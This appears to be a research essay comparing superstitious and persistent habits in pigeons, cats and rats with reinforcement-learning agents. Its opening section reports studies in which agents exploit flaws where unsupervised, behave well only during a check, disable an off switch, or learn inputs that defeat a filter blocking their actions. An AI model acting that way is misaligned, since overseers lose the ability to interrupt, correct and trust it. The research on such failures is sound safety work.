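An honest policy that always chose reality and did the job would average 1.8. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept attempting the exploit, although the supervisor stopped them whenever they tried it in reality. Empirical Sarsa switched to the simulation, where nobody intervened. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well during the check and exploited the flaw afterwards. Langlois and Everitt argue that the agents with the lowest reward may be the most desirable here, because their failed attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

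A method that ignores a supervisor's overrides can also ignore damage to itself. This happened in modified versions of two other tasks from Leike and colleagues. In one, a supervisor may interrupt the agent unless it first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but random actions then often replace the ones it chooses. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky.

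Leike and colleagues had earlier suggested that the difference depended on whether a method is *off-policy*, like Q-learning, which can learn about one policy while following another, or *on-policy*, like Sarsa. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy and still ignores overrides. However, individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies on the off-switch task, which Langlois and Everitt attribute to its fixed learning rate.

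Two practical details can change these results. First, the algorithm must update its estimate for the action that was executed. Leike and colleagues had to modify Rainbow because it would otherwise have updated the estimate for the action the agent proposed. Second, the proofs hold only if the agent keeps carrying out every action in every situation. If a supervisor always blocks an action, the agent never carries it out, and in a table of separate estimates the action keeps its initial value. An agent that started with a high estimate could keep attempting the action indefinitely.

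With policy gradient methods, the effect of an override depends on the return that follows it. If the algorithm credits the wave that the policy chose, and the robot presses the button as often with its arm held as without, the wave remains reward-neutral. If holding the arm makes the robot miss the button, the override acts as a penalty, and the policy may learn to stop waving or to avoid the supervisor. In the off-switch task, A2C learned to disable the switch. Langlois and Everitt also cite work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the filter meant to block its actions.

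### What a human trainer's silence means

When people train an agent by praising and scolding it, they give no feedback on many of its actions. An algorithm can ignore those actions or record a reward of zero for them, but either choice may misrepresent what the trainer meant by not responding.

In *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) asked people to teach a virtual dog to chase away rats. The rats came from 12 points around the edge of the screen, and the dog ran towards one of the four sides. After each run, the trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing. The researchers classified trainers by whether they responded to more than half of the correct actions and more than half of the incorrect ones.

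| Trainer's habit | Sessions with volunteers | Sessions with paid online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on correct and incorrect actions | 93 | 446 |
| Mostly comments on correct actions | 125 | 59 |
| Mostly comments on incorrect actions | 6 | 4 |
| Rarely comments | 3 | 10 |

In most of the volunteers' sessions, silence was therefore more likely after a mistake. Some of these volunteers came from dog-training communities, where many people reward good behaviour and ignore the rest. In the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to train this way. The paid workers, whom Loftin and colleagues recruited without regard to such experience, usually commented on both kinds of action. (Their column covers the three studies that varied the agent's appearance, and only sessions in which the agent got at least half of the task right.)

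Loftin and colleagues model silence with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent with probability μ⁺ after an action she considers correct, and stays silent with probability μ⁻ after one she considers incorrect. The chance of silence is then

- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was correct
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was incorrect

Suppose ε = 0.05 and the trainer mostly comments on correct actions, with μ⁺ = 0.1 and μ⁻ = 0.9. The probability of silence is then 0.14 after a correct action and 0.86 after an incorrect one. An agent that thought its action was 50% likely to be correct should lower that estimate to 14% after a single silence. If the trainer instead mostly punishes mistakes, and the two probabilities of silence are swapped, the agent should raise its estimate to 86%. If the two probabilities are equal, the agent should not change its estimate after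 a silence.

An agent that ignores silence can keep repeating a mistake. If the trainer gives only praise and stays silent after a wrong action, the agent's estimate of that action's value stays at its initial zero, the same as for an untried action. An agent that always breaks ties the same way will then choose the wrong action again, even though the trainer believes her silence made her disapproval clear.

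The first volunteer study compared SABL, an algorithm based on this probability model, with two learners that treated feedback as numbers, one ignoring silence and the other counting it as zero. SABL learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for the others. But this version of SABL also ignored silence, because it assumed that silence was equally likely after correct and incorrect actions. Its advantage must have come from other differences, such as treating praise as evidence that an action was correct instead of averaging it as a reward.

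A second study tested the value of silence more directly by comparing SABL with a version that estimates the trainer's silence rates during training. That version learned the whole task more often and in fewer steps. Only 26 people completed a session, and most of their sessions relied mainly on praise, which is where interpreting silence should help most.

Instructions can change what a trainer's silence means, even for the same task. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes an experiment in which Cederborg and colleagues told trainers that the agent would take their silence as either positive or negative. To perform well, the agent had to interpret silence in the way the trainers had been told it would.

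Feedback also depends on what the trainer expects. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) had online workers train a virtual dog whose movements were in fact scripted. In the first two episodes, the dog walked through forbidden cells, took a safe detour or took the best route. In the third, it always took the detour. Workers rated each step from −50 to 50, and their ratings of the third episode's first step showed how they judged the same action after seeing different earlier behaviour.

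| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the detour | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through forbidden cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | −18 |

MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage. This would explain why trainers often give less feedback as an agent improves, since the advantage of the right action is close to zero once the agent nearly always chooses it.

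The middle row doesn't fit this account well. A dog that repeats its usual detour has an advantage of zero, but workers scolded it at least as harshly as a dog that had got worse. They may have been punishing its failure to improve. The experiment therefore shows that feedback depends on past behaviour, but it doesn't show that people estimate advantages accurately.

COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, replaces the advantage with the trainer's feedback f and changes the policy's parameters by αf∇log π(a | s). When the trainer is silent, f = 0 and the parameters don't change. The policy therefore keeps a well-learned skill after the trainer stops praising it, but also any useless habit that the trainer has never mentioned.

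TAMER, an older method, instead learns to predict the trainer's feedback and chooses the action with the highest prediction. Praise can therefore weaken a behaviour if it is smaller than TAMER predicted. MacGlashan and colleagues gave a wheeled robot many rapid rewards for staying put near a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed put, but a single reward for doing so was smaller than predicted, so the prediction fell and the robot drove forward. With COACH, any praise would have strengthened staying put.

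People can also train an agent by choosing the better of two examples of its behaviour. If both examples show the same habit, the choice between them provides no feedback on it. When each example has an independent 50% chance of showing a habit, exactly one example will show it in half of pairs. When the chance is 95%, this happens in fewer than 10% of pairs, so people have few chances to reject a habit that is nearly universal.

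## What animals do with responses that earn nothing

A human trainer's feedback depends at least partly on what the learner does, but if a timer gives a hungry animal food every 15 seconds, the food arrives regardless of what the animal does. Animals in this situation still move a lot, often in the same way for weeks, and since the 1940s psychologists have disagreed about why.

### Skinner's pigeons

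Skinner described the best-known experiment of this kind in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). He kept eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight. Every 15 seconds, a timer swung a food hopper into the cage and held it there for five seconds, whatever the bird was doing.

Six of the birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between feedings. Another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting a bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums, and one made brushing movements towards the floor without touching it. None of the birds had noticeably done these things before the regular feeding began.

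Skinner attributed the movements to coincidence. Suppose the food arrives just as a bird is turning. The food strengthens turning, so the bird turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the food next arrives. Psychologists call this *adventitious reinforcement*, although in 1948 Skinner wrote only of accidental connections.

However, many deliveries would not coincide with the movement. If a movement takes one second and the bird makes it five times in 15 seconds, about two deliveries in three arrive while the bird is doing something else. The habit grows only if food that arrives during the movement strengthens it by more than food that arrives at other times weakens it. Skinner argued that short intervals help. A pigeon is usually still near the hopper soon after eating, so it is likely to be doing the same thing when the next feeding comes quickly. A short interval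 also leaves less time for unrewarded repetitions. Intervals of one minute were much less effective than 15 seconds, but Skinner could lengthen the interval once a habit was strong. One bird kept repeating its movement at a high rate with two minutes between feedings.

Another bird's habit changed over many hours of being fed once a minute. It began as a sharp turn of the head to the left, then involved the whole body, and ended as a hop from the right foot to the left. Accidental reinforcement allows this drift because the food arrives just as often whichever version the bird performs.

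Skinner compared the pigeons to card players with rituals for changing their luck, and to bowlers who twist their arms after releasing the ball. Staddon, a psychologist who repeated the experiment, objected that Skinner made the comparison persuasive by inviting readers to empathise with the pigeon. Steele (2019) notes that Skinner left out many details of his method, which makes it harder to explain why later experiments gave different results.

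### What pigeons do when food is due

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, kept much fuller records. Four pigeons received food every 12 seconds in one condition and at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds in another. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behaviour over dozens of daily sessions.

Each bird's behaviour settled into two phases. Soon after eating, the birds turned in circles, flapped their wings, pecked at the floor or moved along the wall. These *interim activities* varied from bird to bird. On the regular schedule, each bird then began a *terminal response* about 6 to 8 seconds after food and usually continued it until the next delivery. In all four birds, the terminal response eventually became pecking at the wall that held the hopper.

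Accidental reinforcement doesn't easily explain how pecking took over. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the hopper opening than on anything else, and they were most often doing this when food arrived. This behaviour therefore received the most accidental reinforcement, yet it disappeared abruptly. One bird that had never pecked in earlier sessions switched to pecking between its seventh and eighth. Once a bird had started pecking, it never switched to another terminal response, even over as many as 140 sessions.

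Pecking also closely followed the chance of food. On the irregular schedule, no gap between feedings lasted between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird that had waited just over 13 seconds would get nothing for several more. Two birds pecked slightly less in that period, and one of them briefly went back to turning in circles.

Interim activities need a different explanation, because food rarely arrived during them. Staddon and Simmelhag compare them to how rats fed at intervals drink more water than they need, mostly just after eating, when no more food is due. Animals can therefore develop a regular habit that neither earns food nor happens to coincide with it.

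To explain the terminal response, Staddon and Simmelhag favoured *stimulus substitution*, in which an animal responds to a signal for food partly as it would to the food itself. Pigeons peck at food, so they also peck when the time since the last feeding signals that more is due. Staddon and Simmelhag didn't think this covered every case, since other laboratories had seen pigeons settle on other movements.

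They also describe an experiment by Williams and Williams in which such a response persisted even when penalised. A key lit up for a few seconds before food arrived, and pigeons began to peck it although nothing required them to. They kept pecking even after Williams and Williams arranged for each peck to turn off the light and cancel that delivery of food.

### Trying to train the habit in or out

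Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, set out to explain why the two earlier experiments disagreed. Their first experiment used Skinner's timing and four pigeons in a larger chamber. Within the first two sessions, all four behaved in much the same way. They often circled away from the hopper after eating, then returned to the hopper wall and stepped from side to side. They also bumped the wall with their breasts, scratched it with their feet and bobbed their heads, but they didn't peck it.

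| | Skinner | Staddon and Simmelhag | Timberlake and Lucas, first experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body weight | 75% of normal | 80% | 77.5% |
| Time between feedings | 15 s | 12 s, or 8 s on average | 15 s |
| Access to food | 5 s | 2 s | 5 s |
| Behaviour before food | Different movements in different birds | Pecking at the hopper wall | Stepping, bumping and bobbing along the hopper wall |

The birds behaved similarly, which is evidence against chance as the main cause, because accidents should have strengthened different movements in different birds. They also didn't peck, as simple stimulus substitution would predict they should. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent feeding brings out parts of the pigeon's normal search for food, and that the surroundings determine which parts. When they put the hopper in the middle of a large chamber's floor, the birds circled it much as pigeons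 do when foraging on the ground.

This could also explain some of the variety that Skinner saw. Timberlake and Lucas recognised most of the movements he described as parts of the common pattern. A bird that swings its neck while stepping along a wall looks like a pendulum if the observer records only its most striking movement.

They then tested accidental reinforcement under more favourable conditions. Over three days, they trained two naive pigeons to peck the wall for food and two others to turn in circles. When food began to arrive regardless of behaviour, the trained response was already frequent, so it should often have coincided with food and persisted. But it declined rapidly in all four birds, and the usual movements along the wall replaced it. The training still had some effect, since the birds trained to turn moved around the chamber more and spent more time standing to one side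 of the hopper.

In another experiment, staying near the hopper for three seconds produced food. If accidental reinforcement had been maintaining the movements along the wall, this more reliable connection should have made them much more common. But it made no consistent difference when Timberlake and Lucas kept the total amount of food constant.

They also tried the opposite, withholding food when a bird was close to the hopper wall. All four naive birds still began by stepping, bumping and bobbing there. One continued despite the lost food, one changed to standing at a distance, and two gradually moved to circling and to bobbing towards the middle of the chamber. Birds in the earlier experiments had shown these alternatives without being trained to, so the penalty may have moved the birds from one natural feeding pattern to another.

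Each of these experiments used only four birds, and the disagreement about pecking remains partly unexplained. Shortening access to food to two seconds, as Staddon and Simmelhag had done, didn't produce pecking. Timberlake and Lucas sometimes got pecking with particular strains of pigeon and with longer training.

### Is coincidence enough to teach a response?

Observer's *Predictable Peckers*, a letter in the magazine of the Association for Psychological Science, makes a more general objection to Skinner. It distinguishes *contiguity*, in which a reward closely follows a response, from *contingency*, in which the response changes the chance of a reward. Contingency can be written as a difference between two probabilities:

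P(food | response) − P(food | no response)

Suppose a rat gets food in 10% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and never otherwise. The contingency, which is the difference between those two rates, is 0.10. If an experimenter then adds free food in 10% of the seconds without a press, each press is as likely to precede food as before, but the contingency falls to zero. The letter cites a 1980 experiment by Hammond as evidence that animals don't keep responding reliably when the contingency is zero.

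This shows that a response may not last even if food occasionally follows it by coincidence. It doesn't rule out learning by contiguity, though, because the free food also follows whatever the rat does when it isn't pressing the lever. If coincidence also strengthens grooming and sniffing, they will compete with pressing for the rat's time.

Other evidence suggests that food arriving by coincidence after a response can help maintain it if it is already strong. Timberlake and Lucas discuss an experiment by Herrnstein in which pigeons trained to peck for food kept pecking after the food no longer depended on it. The two pigeons that Timberlake and Lucas trained to peck stopped, but they had received much less training. Timberlake and Lucas also suspected that pigeons find a lighted key a more attractive target than a bare wall. If so, Herrnstein's pigeons may have kept pecking partly because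 the key itself prompted them to.

Pigeons in the same surroundings tend to do similar things when food is due. That claim is better supported than the letter's claim that all pigeons peck around the time food arrives, because Timberlake and Lucas found groups that hardly pecked at all.

### Cats in a puzzle box

In *Cats in a puzzle box*, Guthrie and Horton (1938) filmed cats in a box with a transparent wall. A cat could open the door and get food by pressing against an upright pole. Each cat eventually dropped most of its needless movements and pushed the pole in its own stereotyped way.

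According to Lewis (2021), in *Learning Movements by Association without Reinforcement*, Edwin Guthrie took this to mean that an animal returning to a situation repeats the last thing it did there. In his theory, a reward only takes the animal out of the situation before another movement can replace the last one, and doesn't strengthen that movement. The cat's last movement in the box opened the door, so the cat should repeat it next time, along with any incidental twist or lean.

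In 1979, Bruce Moore and Susan Stuttard offered a simpler explanation. Cats commonly greet people by rubbing against upright objects. The experimenters were watching and the box contained a pole, so the cats may have been rubbing it as a greeting and opening the door by accident. On this view, the experimenters had mistaken an instinctive greeting for something the cats learned in the box. Several psychologists accepted the criticism, and some ridiculed Guthrie for overlooking this explanation.

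Lewis gives two reasons to think that greeting doesn't explain everything. Each cat rubbed in its own way, whereas a general greeting habit would explain only why they all rubbed. In many trials, the cats also opened the door by interrupting a beam of light, which they couldn't rub against, and each cat still repeated its own pose. The greeting habit probably produced much of the behaviour at the pole, while something else kept the details consistent. That could have been learning in the box or a lasting difference in how each cat moves.

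Guthrie and Horton also reported that the cat's movements in the last few seconds before escape were more stable than its earlier ones, as the theory requires. Lewis points out that this reasoning is flawed because the experimenters put the cat back in the box for the next trial, which gave it nearly as many chances to replace its final movements as its earlier ones.

He tested the idea with simulated cats on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. Each cat remembered only the last move it had made from each square and repeated that move when it returned, except for a 5% chance of moving at random. Over 30 trials, a typical cat repeated its final five moves exactly in about 13 earlier trials, compared with about 17 for five moves from an earlier part of the route, because random moves had more time to divert it before it reached the end.

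The simulation covers positions but not postures, so it can't show what real cats remembered. But their last movements might also look alike because a successful trial has to end at the trigger, while the cat can spend the time before that anywhere in the box.

### Extinction and occasional reward

*Extinction* is the decline of a learned response after its reward stops, and it can take a long time. When Skinner turned off the timer that fed his hopping pigeon, the bird made more than 10,000 further hops before it nearly stopped, even though hopping had never produced the food.

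That bird had eaten once a minute, so most of its hops had gone unrewarded even during training. Animals generally keep responding longer after rewards stop if they were previously rewarded only some of the time, which psychologists call the *partial reinforcement extinction effect*. One explanation is that occasional reward makes the change harder to detect. A rat that has always received food for pressing a lever encounters something new on the first unrewarded press. If only one press in 20 produced food, at random, the rat has often made 20 presses in a row without getting any.

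| Chance of food per press in training | Unrewarded presses needed before a run that long has less than a 5% chance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 5% | 59 |

The figures show how much evidence the animal would need if it compares its recent luck with its past luck. That comparison can't fully explain the extra persistence, because in 1962 H. M. Jenkins and John Theios separately reported that the persistence survived a period of regular reward between the occasional reward and extinction. After that period, an unrewarded response should have been just as surprising to animals that had first been rewarded occasionally as to those that had always been rewarded regularly.

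Abram Amsel's theory explains this better. An animal that sometimes goes unrewarded feels frustration, continues anyway, and later gets its reward, so it learns to keep responding when frustrated. John Capaldi proposed a similar process in which the memory of recent failures becomes a cue for trying again. In both theories, a period of regular reward doesn't remove what the animal has learned about failure.

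### Responses that return after extinction

A response that has disappeared may still be easy to bring back. After Skinner's pigeon had stopped hopping, he restarted the timer that delivered food. The first delivery had a slight effect and the second a larger one, and the hopping then rose smoothly to its old rate. When he extinguished the hop again and restarted the timer, the bird began walking around the cage instead, and the hop never returned.

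Skinner took the change of habit as evidence that accidents had selected each response. Timberlake and Lucas repeated the procedure with four birds and got a different result. After 12 sessions without food, the birds stood still for nearly the whole session. When regular feeding resumed, they quickly returned to their usual movements along the wall.

The food could have produced the pigeons' movements afresh, so the movements don't prove that earlier learning survived extinction. A response that returns without further reward is better evidence. Ivan Pavlov found that a dog that had stopped salivating at a signal would often salivate at it again after a rest, a result known as *spontaneous recovery*. No food had followed the signal in the meantime, so nothing could have retrained the dog.

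A change of place can also bring a response back. A rat may learn to respond in one chamber, stop in another where responding earns nothing, and start again when it returns to the first. This is called *renewal*, and Mark Bouton and others have studied it extensively. It suggests that part of what the rat learned was that the response doesn't work in the second chamber, and that it kept at least some of what it had learned in the first. When an animal stops responding during extinction, that is therefore weak evidence that it has forgotten the response.

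### How animals drop needless movements

Extinction removes responses when the reward stops, but Guthrie and Horton's cats dropped most of their needless movements while they were still escaping and eating. A cat that doesn't scratch itself before opening the door saves a little energy and usually gets its food sooner. Animals that can choose between equal rewards tend to prefer the one that comes after a shorter delay.

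However, animals don't drop every needless movement that takes effort. Staddon and Simmelhag's hungry pigeons still flapped their wings between feedings after weeks of daily sessions, although flapping used energy. The food came on a timer, so flapping neither produced it nor delayed it.

Animals may also find short routes without comparing how efficient they are. In *Finding minimal action sequences with a simple evaluation of actions*, Shah and Gurney (2014) studied learning rules that use only whether an outcome occurred. They focused on *action discovery*, in which an animal repeats what it did just before a surprising event, such as a light coming on, and gradually finds out which actions caused it. They argue that the brain's reinforcement signals during this process come too quickly to reflect the actions' efficiency.

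Their simulated animal had to cross a 12-by-12 grid. It could move in eight directions and had 115 steps to reach the goal, so a huge number of wasteful routes would succeed. Moves carried no penalty, and a late success counted as much as an early one. When the animal reached the goal, the rule strengthened every action it had taken on the way, but did so faster for actions closer to the goal.

The simulated animals found the shortest sequence and kept to it for a long time. With much more training, however, unnecessary actions came back.

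A simplified example shows how both results can follow from the same rule. Suppose that at one square, a direct action leads to the goal three steps later and a detour ten steps later. Each success moves the strength of the chosen action towards 1 by a fraction that starts at 10% and shrinks by a tenth for every step to the goal. The fraction is therefore 7.3% for the direct action and 3.5% for the detour.

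| Successes with each action | Strength of direct action | Strength of detour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The direct action gains strength faster, so an animal that prefers stronger actions will take it more often at first. But both actions approach the same strength, since both reach the goal. If the animal keeps trying the detour occasionally, the detour eventually becomes as strong as the direct action, and the rule no longer favours the shorter route.

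Shah and Gurney conclude that a separate process must weaken the reinforcement as learning goes on. They suggest that this happens once the animal can predict the outcome. Activity in dopamine neurons, which carries reinforcement signals in the brain, does decline as a reward becomes predictable. Without this decline, their model implies, an animal would start adding useless actions to a routine it had already perfected. The simulation shows only that this could happen in animals.

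Lewis's simulated cats dropped movements in another way, without any reward. Suppose a cat leaves a square heading east, wanders in a circle back to the same square, and then leaves heading south and escapes. It remembers only the move south, so next time it skips the circle. The median number of moves to escape fell from about 19,000 on the first trial to about 250 on the twentieth, and nearly all of the improvement came right after the first escape. The cats still took many more moves than the 34 on the shortest route, because remembering only the last move from each square removes circles but not detours that never cross themselves.

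Lewis then added two local rules. When a cat was about to undo its previous move, it usually replaced that move with a random one. When it turned a corner, it usually swapped the order of the two moves, which could bring opposite moves together so that the first rule could remove them. With these changes, the median cat took the shortest route by its eleventh escape. Becoming more efficient therefore doesn't show that an animal minds effort or delay, since a learner penalised for neither can also lose needless movements.

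### Movements that help an animal keep time

Some movements that look idle may help an animal to wait. Many experiments reward a response only after a certain interval, and animals often pace or turn in circles until then. Psychologists have called this *mediating behaviour* because they thought it helped the animal time its response. An animal that completes a ten-second routine before responding will wait about ten seconds, without having to judge the time in any other way.

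In Staddon and Simmelhag's records, pigeons performed interim activities in a nearly fixed order. The later an activity began, the less time the bird spent on it, and the gaps between activities shortened too. If each activity had triggered the next, a late start would have delayed everything that followed, but the birds caught up. This suggests that their sense of the time since food controlled the movements, rather than the other way round.

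Rats provide stronger evidence that movement can help. In *Turning the body into a clock*, Safaie, Jurado-Parras and colleagues (2020) trained rats on a motorised treadmill. A rat earned a reward only if it approached the front of the treadmill after a fixed interval had passed. Most rats developed the same routine by trial and error. They began near the front, let the belt carry them to the back and then ran forward. The belt moved at a constant speed, so the ride took up most of the wait.

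The trip to the back seems to have helped the rats time their approach, even though it began and ended close to the reward. Trained rats were less accurate on trials in which they didn't follow the routine. But distraction could have made them both abandon the routine and misjudge the time, so Safaie and colleagues trained new rats in versions of the task that made the routine difficult or impossible. These rats never became as accurate as the first group.

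## How far the animal accounts apply to trained policies

Animals and trained policies can repeat the same kind of useless movement for different reasons. Few experiments seem to have tested artificial agents with the procedures used on animals, and much of the comparison therefore depends on how the learning algorithms work.

### Chance strengthening

Skinner's account describes a policy trained with a low baseline better than it describes pigeons. Such a policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour.

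The average update behaves differently. For a choice between waving and keeping still, controlled by one logit, it equals

π(wave) · π(still) · (E[R | wave] − E[R | still])

When the reward is all or nothing, the difference in brackets is the contingency that Observer's letter cites against Skinner. A single update therefore depends on what happened to coincide with the reward, as Skinner thought learning did in pigeons. The average over many attempts depends on contingency, as his critics think learning does in animals. A large batch brings each update closer to that average. A pigeon has no equivalent of a batch, because it experiences one feeding at a time.

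An accurate baseline also prevents chance strengthening when reward always arrives, because every advantage is then zero. Animals show something similar. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an experiment by Kamin in which rats first learned that a noise predicted a shock. When Kamin then added a light to the noise, the rats learned nothing new from the light, because the shock no longer surprised them. If the same holds for food and movements, food on a regular timer should stop strengthening a pigeon's movements once the bird expects the food.

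### An agent that waits in the corner

Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, directly compared a trained agent with Skinner's pigeons. They used A2C, a policy gradient method with a learned baseline, to train agents on a game called Invest. A green banker in the game takes 3 points from the agent, disappears, and returns 5 points after 30 time steps. Two other bankers offer larger profits after 60 and 90 steps.

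All five agents learned to invest with the green banker, run to the far right of the board and wait in a corner. When the banker came back, they ran over, invested again and returned to the corner. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. The agent's position didn't affect the payment, and the trip delayed the next investment.

Bontrager and colleagues suggest that the agent first wandered off after investing and happened to be in that spot when the points arrived. This could explain why different agents chose different corners, but not why all five went to the far side, since accidents should have left them in more varied places. Timberlake and Lucas made the same argument about their pigeons.

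The walk may have helped the agents track the time since they invested. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that it took about as long as the payment took to arrive. The screen the agents learned from probably didn't show how long ago they had invested, but their position during the walk would have indicated this. The algorithm could then learn that reaching the corner after investing meant points were due, and so that investing was worthwhile.

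If so, the walk resembles the treadmill ride that helped rats time their approach, except that the rats had to wait for the right moment to earn their reward, while the agent was rewarded wherever it stood. The walk would have helped the agent discover that investing earned reward, and might be vestigial once it had learned this.

Keeping a trained agent beside the banker could test whether it still needs to walk to the corner. If it invests again as soon as it can, it no longer needs the walk. But blocking the walk also puts the agent in an unfamiliar situation, so retraining agents with a countdown on the screen would be a better test of how the habit arose. If they no longer walk to the corner, the walk was probably a way to time the wait. Bontrager and colleagues also suggest testing a larger board, which might let agents learn to use the slower bankers.

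Iskander and colleagues cite this study when they warn of superstition in Roller Champions. Their remedy, larger batches, would reduce accidental habits but might not remove a walk that helps the algorithm learn. Skinner gave rewards on a timer regardless of what his animals did, but neither study rewarded its agents this way.

### Prior tendencies

Skinner's critics found that much of what pigeons do while waiting for food comes from their normal foraging. This explanation partly applies to pretrained language models, because they also start reinforcement learning with established behaviours.

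In both animals and trained policies, a trained response can give way to an older one. A KL penalty pulls a language model's neutral habits back towards their original frequencies, much as Timberlake and Lucas's trained pigeons ended up stepping along the wall. But without a KL penalty or something similar, the model doesn't systematically return to its old habits.

The pigeons' movements also depend on when food is due. A language model learns its habits of phrasing mainly by predicting text, so those habits need not be related to reward.

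Random rewards affected Qwen-Math and Llama models differently, which is some evidence that the starting model matters, but it doesn't show that training only brought out existing habits.

Similar behaviour across pigeons or across training runs makes chance a less likely explanation, but runs from one pretrained model also share that model's habits. Training several different base models on the same task would help to show where a habit comes from. If all of them develop it, it probably comes from the task or the algorithm, and if only one does, it probably comes from that model. The Invest agents started from different random weights, so their shared behaviour more likely comes from the game or the algorithm.

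### Extinction when nothing earns reward

Animals usually respond less after reward stops. Policy gradient training doesn't produce this decline by itself. If every action now earns 0, the average update is

E[(0 − b) ∇log π(a | s)] = −b · E[∇log π(a | s)] = 0

for any baseline b that doesn't depend on the action. A robot that used to earn points by waving therefore has no systematic reason to wave less.

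Individual updates can still look like extinction. Just after the reward stops, the baseline is still close to 1, so every attempt has an advantage of about −1. If the robot waves 90% of the time and the step size is 1, each wave lowers the waving logit by 0.1 and each attempt without a wave raises it by 0.9. These changes average to zero, but over only a few attempts the habit would probably appear to weaken slightly.

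The updates soon fade as the baseline adjusts. According to *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026), a value estimate with a constant learning rate η approaches its target exponentially, as the learning curves of animals in mazes do. With η = 0.1, the baseline falls from 1 to 0.35 after ten unrewarded attempts and to 0.005 after 50. By then, chance has typically moved the waving rate to between 82% and 95%, where it stays. Under GRPO, the updates stop immediately because all the rewards in a group are equal.

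The habit fades systematically if an alternative earns more reward. Suppose keeping still earns 0.1 and waving earns nothing. If the robot follows the average update with a step size of 1, it needs about 130 updates to go from waving 90% of the time to 50%. If it starts at 99.9%, it needs about 10,000, because it rarely samples keeping still.

A value learner can extinguish the habit. Each unrewarded wave changes its estimate from Q to (1 − η)Q, so with η = 0.1 an estimate of 1 falls to 0.35 after ten waves and 0.12 after 20. If the alternative has an estimate of 0 and the learner chooses by softmax with a temperature of 0.1, the probability of waving falls from nearly 100% to 97% after ten waves, 77% after 20 and 54% after 40. But a learner that always takes the action with the highest estimate would keep waving, because the estimate approaches 0 without falling below it. It stops only if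 a small penalty or an estimation error makes the estimate for waving lower than the estimate for the alternative.

*Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?* (Fox and Loewenstein, 2025) explains that policy gradient methods need some estimate of value to learn, but their basic versions don't use a stored value to choose an action. Methods such as PPO do store a value estimate, but normally use it only to calculate advantages.

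Extinction doesn't prove that animals are value learners. A rat that stops pressing a lever saves effort and can groom or explore instead, so stopping may well be more rewarding than pressing. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* reports that a policy-learning model fitted the behaviour of nine mice better than a matched value-learning model. The comparison covered how the mice acquired a response, so it doesn't show which model better describes extinction.

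### Tests of extinction in artificial agents

Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, tested a value learner in a simulated T-shaped maze. For 200 trials under white light, the agent earned 20 points for reaching the end of the left arm. The light then turned blue and the reward stopped, and the agent soon went left much less often. When the white light came back, still without reward, the agent returned to the left arm before gradually giving it up again. When the light never changed, the habit didn't return.

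This matches renewal in animals. *Reconciling reinforcement learning models with behavioral extinction and renewal* (2007) points out that earlier value-learning models couldn't reproduce renewal because they treated extinction as unlearning. A learner with a single estimate for turning left has no earlier value to restore once that estimate has fallen. Kappel and Cheng's network could instead give the same turn different values under white and blue light.

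The agent also continued to train on stored experiences from the rewarded trials, and renewal depended strongly on this replay. *Context-dependent extinction learning emerging from raw sensory inputs* (Walther, Diekmann and colleagues, 2021) had reported renewal in agents that stored 5,000 experiences but not in agents that stored 150. A policy trained only on fresh attempts does not replay earlier rewarded trials, but it could still show renewal if what it learned under blue light had little effect on its behaviour under white light.

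Spontaneous recovery applies less well to trained policies. A stored policy's parameters don't change while it is idle, so a habit won't come back simply because time has passed.

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained policy gradient agents with PPO. The agents first learned habits under altered rewards, which Prasad used as models of psychiatric disorders, and then continued training with the alteration either kept or removed.

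| Altered reward | Measure of behaviour | Alteration kept | Alteration removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus for returning to a checkpoint | Checking rate | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Bonus for occupying a "drug" tile | Share of time on the tile | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Penalty when threats are in view | Choice of the risky, high-value goal | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Charge for moving forward | Share of forward moves | 0.00 | 0.20 |

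The agents stopped checking and occupying the tile once these behaviours no longer earned a bonus, probably because they found that going to the goal gave more reward. Avoidance mostly persisted, although the safe goal was worth only 15% as much as the risky one. According to Prasad, the agents almost never tried the risky route, so they couldn't learn that it had become better. Offering a reward on that route failed for the same reason.

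A temporary penalty on the safe route forced the agents to try the risky one, and they still chose the risky goal 93% of the time after the penalty had faded to zero. Prasad compares this with exposure therapy, in which people confront what they fear. The figures for removing the alteration come from only five runs per habit, so a score of 0.20 could mean that a single run recovered. Still, they suggest that a habit that lowers reward can survive if the policy doesn't sample the better alternative.

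### Partial reinforcement

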